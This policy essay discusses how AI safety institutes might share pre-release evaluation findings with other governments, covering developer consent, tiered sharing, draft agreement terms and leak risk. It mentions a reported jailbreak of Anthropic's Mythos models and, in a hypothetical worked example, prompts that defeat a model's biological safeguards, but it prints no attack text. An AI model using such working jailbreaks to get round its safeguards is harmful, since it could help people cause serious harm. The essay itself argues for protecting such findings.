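The commercial secrets in an AI report lose their value at different speeds. A competitor could use scores for an unreleased model to learn what is about to be released, but the scores matter much less once anyone can test the model. A description of how the developer's filters work may stay valuable for years, and so may the model's raw reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model.

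Hazardous information is a harder problem, because transcripts from a model without safeguards can contain usable attack code. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that testers' own work might produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received. If a foreign official leaked such material and someone used it, the public would probably blame the developer as well as the official.

A developer can also lose its market because of a finding. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after officials learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language article that cites the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic took its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic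 to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that by the end of the month the government had allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions. After this episode, a developer will hesitate to let ten governments read about its next jailbreak, since any of them might react the same way.

Liability gives company lawyers another reason to refuse consent. A detailed report is written proof that the developer knew about a weakness on a certain date. Each additional recipient could give an injured person another country in which to ask a court to order the report's disclosure. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software vendor, reports that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such a policy would not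 bind foreign regulators and would probably not stop private claims.

Rival states might try to steal the findings from whichever recipient had the weakest security. Friendly governments are a similar but milder concern, because some have their own AI companies to support, such as Mistral in France.

A developer might be willing to consent, but its own government might object. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold models from AISI until the US had reviewed them, a senior official said the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relayed the remarks from Politico. The claim about existing policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release, unless US officials had finished their own review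 first.

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the arrangement was, he said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

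One developer's published policy suggests how far consent might go. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the developer's promise to "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This may include its evaluation design, results and any robustness tests, subject to adequate confidentiality and security. That is most of what a second institute would want, but the policy applies only to severe risks, and the developer decides what to send. The paper gave the policy half marks for sharing results, partly for that reason.

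### Thurnherr's three tiers

The most detailed public proposal on what institutes should share is Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which covers what the British and American institutes should send to the international network. Thurnherr starts from the two institutes' interests. Sharing can build agreement about risks, earn other countries' trust and increase the number of institutes able to do useful work. It can also damage relations with developers and make a leak more likely.

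Thurnherr asks whether information that would be useful to share could be proprietary, and whether a leak could advance sensitive AI research or increase national security risks. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information. If either answer is yes, it should not share the information with the network for now, although it might still share it with a trusted ally. Otherwise, at least one answer is unclear, and the institute should decide case by case.

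| Tier | What the institute should do | Information |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share with the network by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of AI incidents |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Early safety research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; pre-release test results, once the model is out; results of tests after release |
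| "High Trust" | Withhold from the network by default; possibly share with trusted allies | Pre-release test results, before the model is out; access to unreleased models; proprietary model information; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

The same test result can therefore move between tiers on the day of release. Before release, a leak could help the developer's competitors or a rival state. Afterwards the commercial risk falls, but Thurnherr warns that sharing detailed results without the developer's agreement could still harm the relationship. She also points out that leaked results can lead malicious actors to research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

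She mainly warns that institutes may lose access if they overshare. If no law compels developers to share information, they can withhold it, and an institute may not know what to ask for. Cooperation on standards would probably suffer too. The warning is plausible, but there is no public case of a developer cutting off an institute for sharing too much. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but no organization outside the US had access at the time, which suggests that oversharing was not the reason.

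Thurnherr also mentions that if institutes avoid all duplication, they may end up with a research "monoculture", in which nobody checks the first result. A developer would welcome one test that every government accepted, but an error in it would then mislead all of them.

Thurnherr's framework does not include the developer's consent. Adding it would largely settle the first test, because a developer can agree to disclose its own secrets. It would not settle the second, because by her reasoning a working method for defeating safeguards belongs in the highest tier even if the developer consents.

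Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad and that the framework will need frequent revision. Its assumption that the British and American institutes are joint leaders has already weakened, because the American one now has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press.

### The case for a legal duty

Requiring consent lets developers choose who learns of their models' faults. A developer could approve the release of a flattering report and block a damaging one. A government that received only approved reports would get too favourable a picture of AI models in general. The people whom a dangerous model might harm have no say in the developer's choice.

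A medicines company has a reason to consent, because refusing usually means a slower review of its own data. An AI developer that refuses can usually keep selling, and the other government has no file to review instead.

Supporters of a duty can also argue that safety claims need evidence that others can check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same reasoning applies to a government that has to rely on a developer's summary. The EU has accepted part of this argument, since the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators without the developer's consent.

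The main objection is practical, because most leading developers are American and a British or Australian law could reach them only through their business in those countries. A developer might respond by giving the local institute less access before release, as Thurnherr fears. A US law would be much more effective, but the Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements on testing, and an American duty might well require sharing only within the US government.

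A narrow duty to warn would avoid much of this difficulty. Institutes could need the developer's consent to share routine findings, while the law required them to warn other governments about a severe danger even without it. US medicines law makes a similar exception to consent for dangerous drugs. A warning would also need less detail than a full report, so it would expose fewer secrets.

Institutes could discourage refusals even without a new law. AISI could publish a list of the models it had tested and name the developers that had declined to let it share the findings. Other governments might then suspect that the withheld reports contained bad results, which would give developers with good results a reason to consent. WHO publishes no such list, so its procedure does not create this pressure.

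### Draft terms

WHO's forms provide a starting point for an agreement on AI findings. The drafts below are proposals. No government or developer has adopted them.

| Clause | Draft term | Does WHO's version carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipients | The developer names each institute and a contact post there | Yes |
| One purpose | The recipient uses the findings only to assess this model's risks to its country and advise on protection | In principle, but the purpose needs new wording |
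| No onward transfer | The recipient passes nothing on without written permission, except an urgent warning that omits the method | Yes, with the exception added |
| Marked deletions | The institute decides what to delete and marks the place, type and reason | No, the developer must not decide |
| Duration | Commercial secrecy ends on a fixed date; secrecy for hazardous findings ends only when the institute agrees | No, one period does not suit both |
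| Withdrawal | The developer can stop future sharing but cannot recall findings already sent | No, WHO's rule must be reversed |
| Updates | The institute warns of a serious new weakness within three days and reports other important changes within 30 | Partly, 30 days is too slow for urgent findings |
| Breach | The recipient reports a leak within 24 hours and receives nothing more until it passes a security review | No, WHO's forms lack these duties |

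If the consent letter named the recipients, a developer could agree to share the report with Australia and Canada but not with the Commission, which could fine it. WHO allows its consent letter to name a job instead of an individual, which would suit institutes with high staff turnover. However, the developer would have to consent by category of finding, because it may never see everything in the report. AISI has said it is still working out how to tell developers about findings that may bear on national security.

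The purpose clause, which limits how the recipient may use the report, needs the most drafting. A medicines regulator uses the report to decide an application, but an AI institute has no application to decide. "AI safety research" would be too broad a purpose, because it could cover almost anything. Developers would also want to keep the findings out of enforcement cases. A recipient with legal powers can hardly promise to ignore a violation, but it could agree to open its own inquiry and collect its own evidence rather than rely on the shared report.

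WHO and the relying authority also agree not to mention their relationship in advertising without written permission. An AI agreement should extend this rule to the developer, because a claim that four governments had reviewed its model would imply an approval that no institute had given.

The ban on onward transfer should cover software as well as people. Transcripts can be so long that reviewers need an AI model to analyse them. If an institute sent Anthropic's transcripts to a model running on OpenAI's servers, it would be giving them to a competitor. The recipient should therefore use only software that it controls or that the developer has approved.

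Under WHO's 2018 guideline, the company and the reference authority agree on what to mask. For AI findings, the developer could propose deletions, but the institute should decide, since it has less reason to hide the model's faults. The report should also mark each deletion with who requested it, so that recipients can ask about those the developer requested.

An unreleased model's scores could stop being confidential soon after release, while a description of its filters might need protection for several years. The developer and the institute could set an end date for confidentiality for each type of commercial information. Hazardous findings have no natural end date. A working attack may become harmless once the developer fixes the weakness, but nobody can fix every copy of an open-weight model.

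Under WHO's procedure, the relying authority must stop using a report when the manufacturer leaves. The same rule would be dangerous for AI findings, because a developer could withdraw a critical report just after an accident, when other governments needed it most. The draft therefore limits withdrawal to future findings. This will make some developers more reluctant to sign, but a government would gain little from the agreement if it could lose its evidence at any time.

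Updates must identify the exact version of the model. A developer may change the safeguards between the institute's test and the public release, so a result for one version may be wrong for the other. WHO faces a milder form of this problem when a change to a medicine is still under review. It lets the relying authority base its decision on the approved version, take the pending change into account, or wait. The recipient of an AI report could make the same choice if it knew what had changed. Institutes could ignore minor changes, such as a new screen layout, much as WHO excuses changes that matter only in the reference authority's region.

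The duty to report a leak within 24 hours is meant to give the developer time to block an attack. Recipients should also meet a security standard before they receive anything. A reasonable minimum would be AISI's own practice of limiting access to named staff and regularly hiring specialists to try to break into its systems. The developer, the institute and the recipient should all sign the same agreement, so that the developer could enforce it directly. Under WHO's procedure, by contrast, the company does not sign the relying authority's undertaking.

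WHO's forms have no clause on the manufacturer's home government, but an AI agreement needs one. If a government asks the developer to stop an exchange, the developer should tell the recipient where the law allows. The recipient would then know that the findings exist and could raise the matter through diplomatic channels.

### A worked example

Suppose AISI tests Heron, a hypothetical model, three weeks before its release. Heron completes a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 20 attempts. The testers also find a set of prompts that defeats its biological safeguards nine times out of ten. Canada and Australia ask for the report, and the developer consents under the draft terms. AISI could divide the report as follows.

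| Part of the report | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, number of attempts, computing budget and known errors | Sent in full | Readers need these to judge the results, and they give an attacker little help |
| Testers' reasoning, and their questions to the developer with the answers | Sent in full, with trade secrets marked | They explain how the testers reached their conclusions |
| Plan written before the tests, without its detailed attack scenarios | Sent in full | It contains few of the developer's secrets |
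| Test tasks and transcripts of the 20 attacks | Read on secure premises | They contain usable attack steps, and developers could train models on leaked tasks |
| Developer's description of its filters | Read on secure premises | It is a trade secret and could help people evade the filters |
| Prompts that defeat the biological safeguards, and Heron's answers | Withheld | A leak could help someone cause serious harm |

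Sharing the plan would take little extra work because AISI already writes one before it receives a model, setting out the tasks, the scoring rules and the expected form of the results. The attack scenarios behind the tests are more sensitive because they may describe particular threats.

A Canadian reviewer who received the first three parts would learn that Heron failed 14 times, and that 9 of those attempts ended when the computing budget ran out. To find out whether Heron was stuck or still making progress in those 9, she could read the transcripts in London or in a secure room at the British High Commission in Ottawa. If Heron was still advancing in 7 of them, she could warn Canadian companies that a better-funded attacker would probably succeed more often than the score suggests, a conclusion she could not draw from a system card alone.

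She could not check the finding on biological safeguards in the same way. AISI could instead run the prompts in her presence, hiding their text and the dangerous parts of the answers. She would see that the safeguards failed without learning how to defeat them. This would be weaker evidence than running the test herself, but it might be enough for Canada to ask the developer about a fix.

If the developer then corrected the weakness, AISI would test Heron again and tell both countries the result. AISI could let the reviewer read the old prompts on its premises, unless those prompts also worked on other models.

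Under Thurnherr's framework, AISI would share these findings only with trusted allies before release. After release, it could reconsider sharing them with the rest of the network, but it would still withhold the prompts.

### How the number of recipients affects the risk of a leak

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1 percent chance of leaking the findings in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year with *n* recipients is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The 1 percent figure is illustrative, because no institute has published a leak rate.

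| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 65 | 48% | 96% |

The middle row has about as many recipients as the international network has members. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, so a member that shared its findings with all the others would have nine recipients and face a yearly risk of about 9 percent. The last row corresponds to the 65 countries whose regulators had joined WHO's procedure by November 2025.

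The results depend heavily on the assumed rate. If each recipient had a yearly chance of only 0.1 percent, the risk would be about 1 percent with 10 recipients and 6 percent with 65. To keep the yearly risk with 65 recipients below 10 percent, each would need a rate below about 0.16 percent, roughly one-sixth of the rate assumed in the example.

Leaks may not be independent either. If every institute used the same file-sharing platform, one flaw could expose all the copies at once. If each institute's chance of a leak stays the same, this correlation lowers the chance of any leak in a given year, but a single failure can do more damage. The calculation also leaves out leaks from the institute that wrote the report, which could happen even if it shared nothing.

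The harm from a leak depends on what information gets out. A manufacturer loses money if its factory's production details leak, but a single leak of the prompts that defeat Heron's safeguards could let anyone with access to an unfixed version use them. An arrangement with 65 members might be acceptable for sharing scores and testing standards but reckless for sharing working attacks. Many member countries also have no institute that could analyse a transcript, so a quick warning with advice on protection would probably be more useful to them than the full report.
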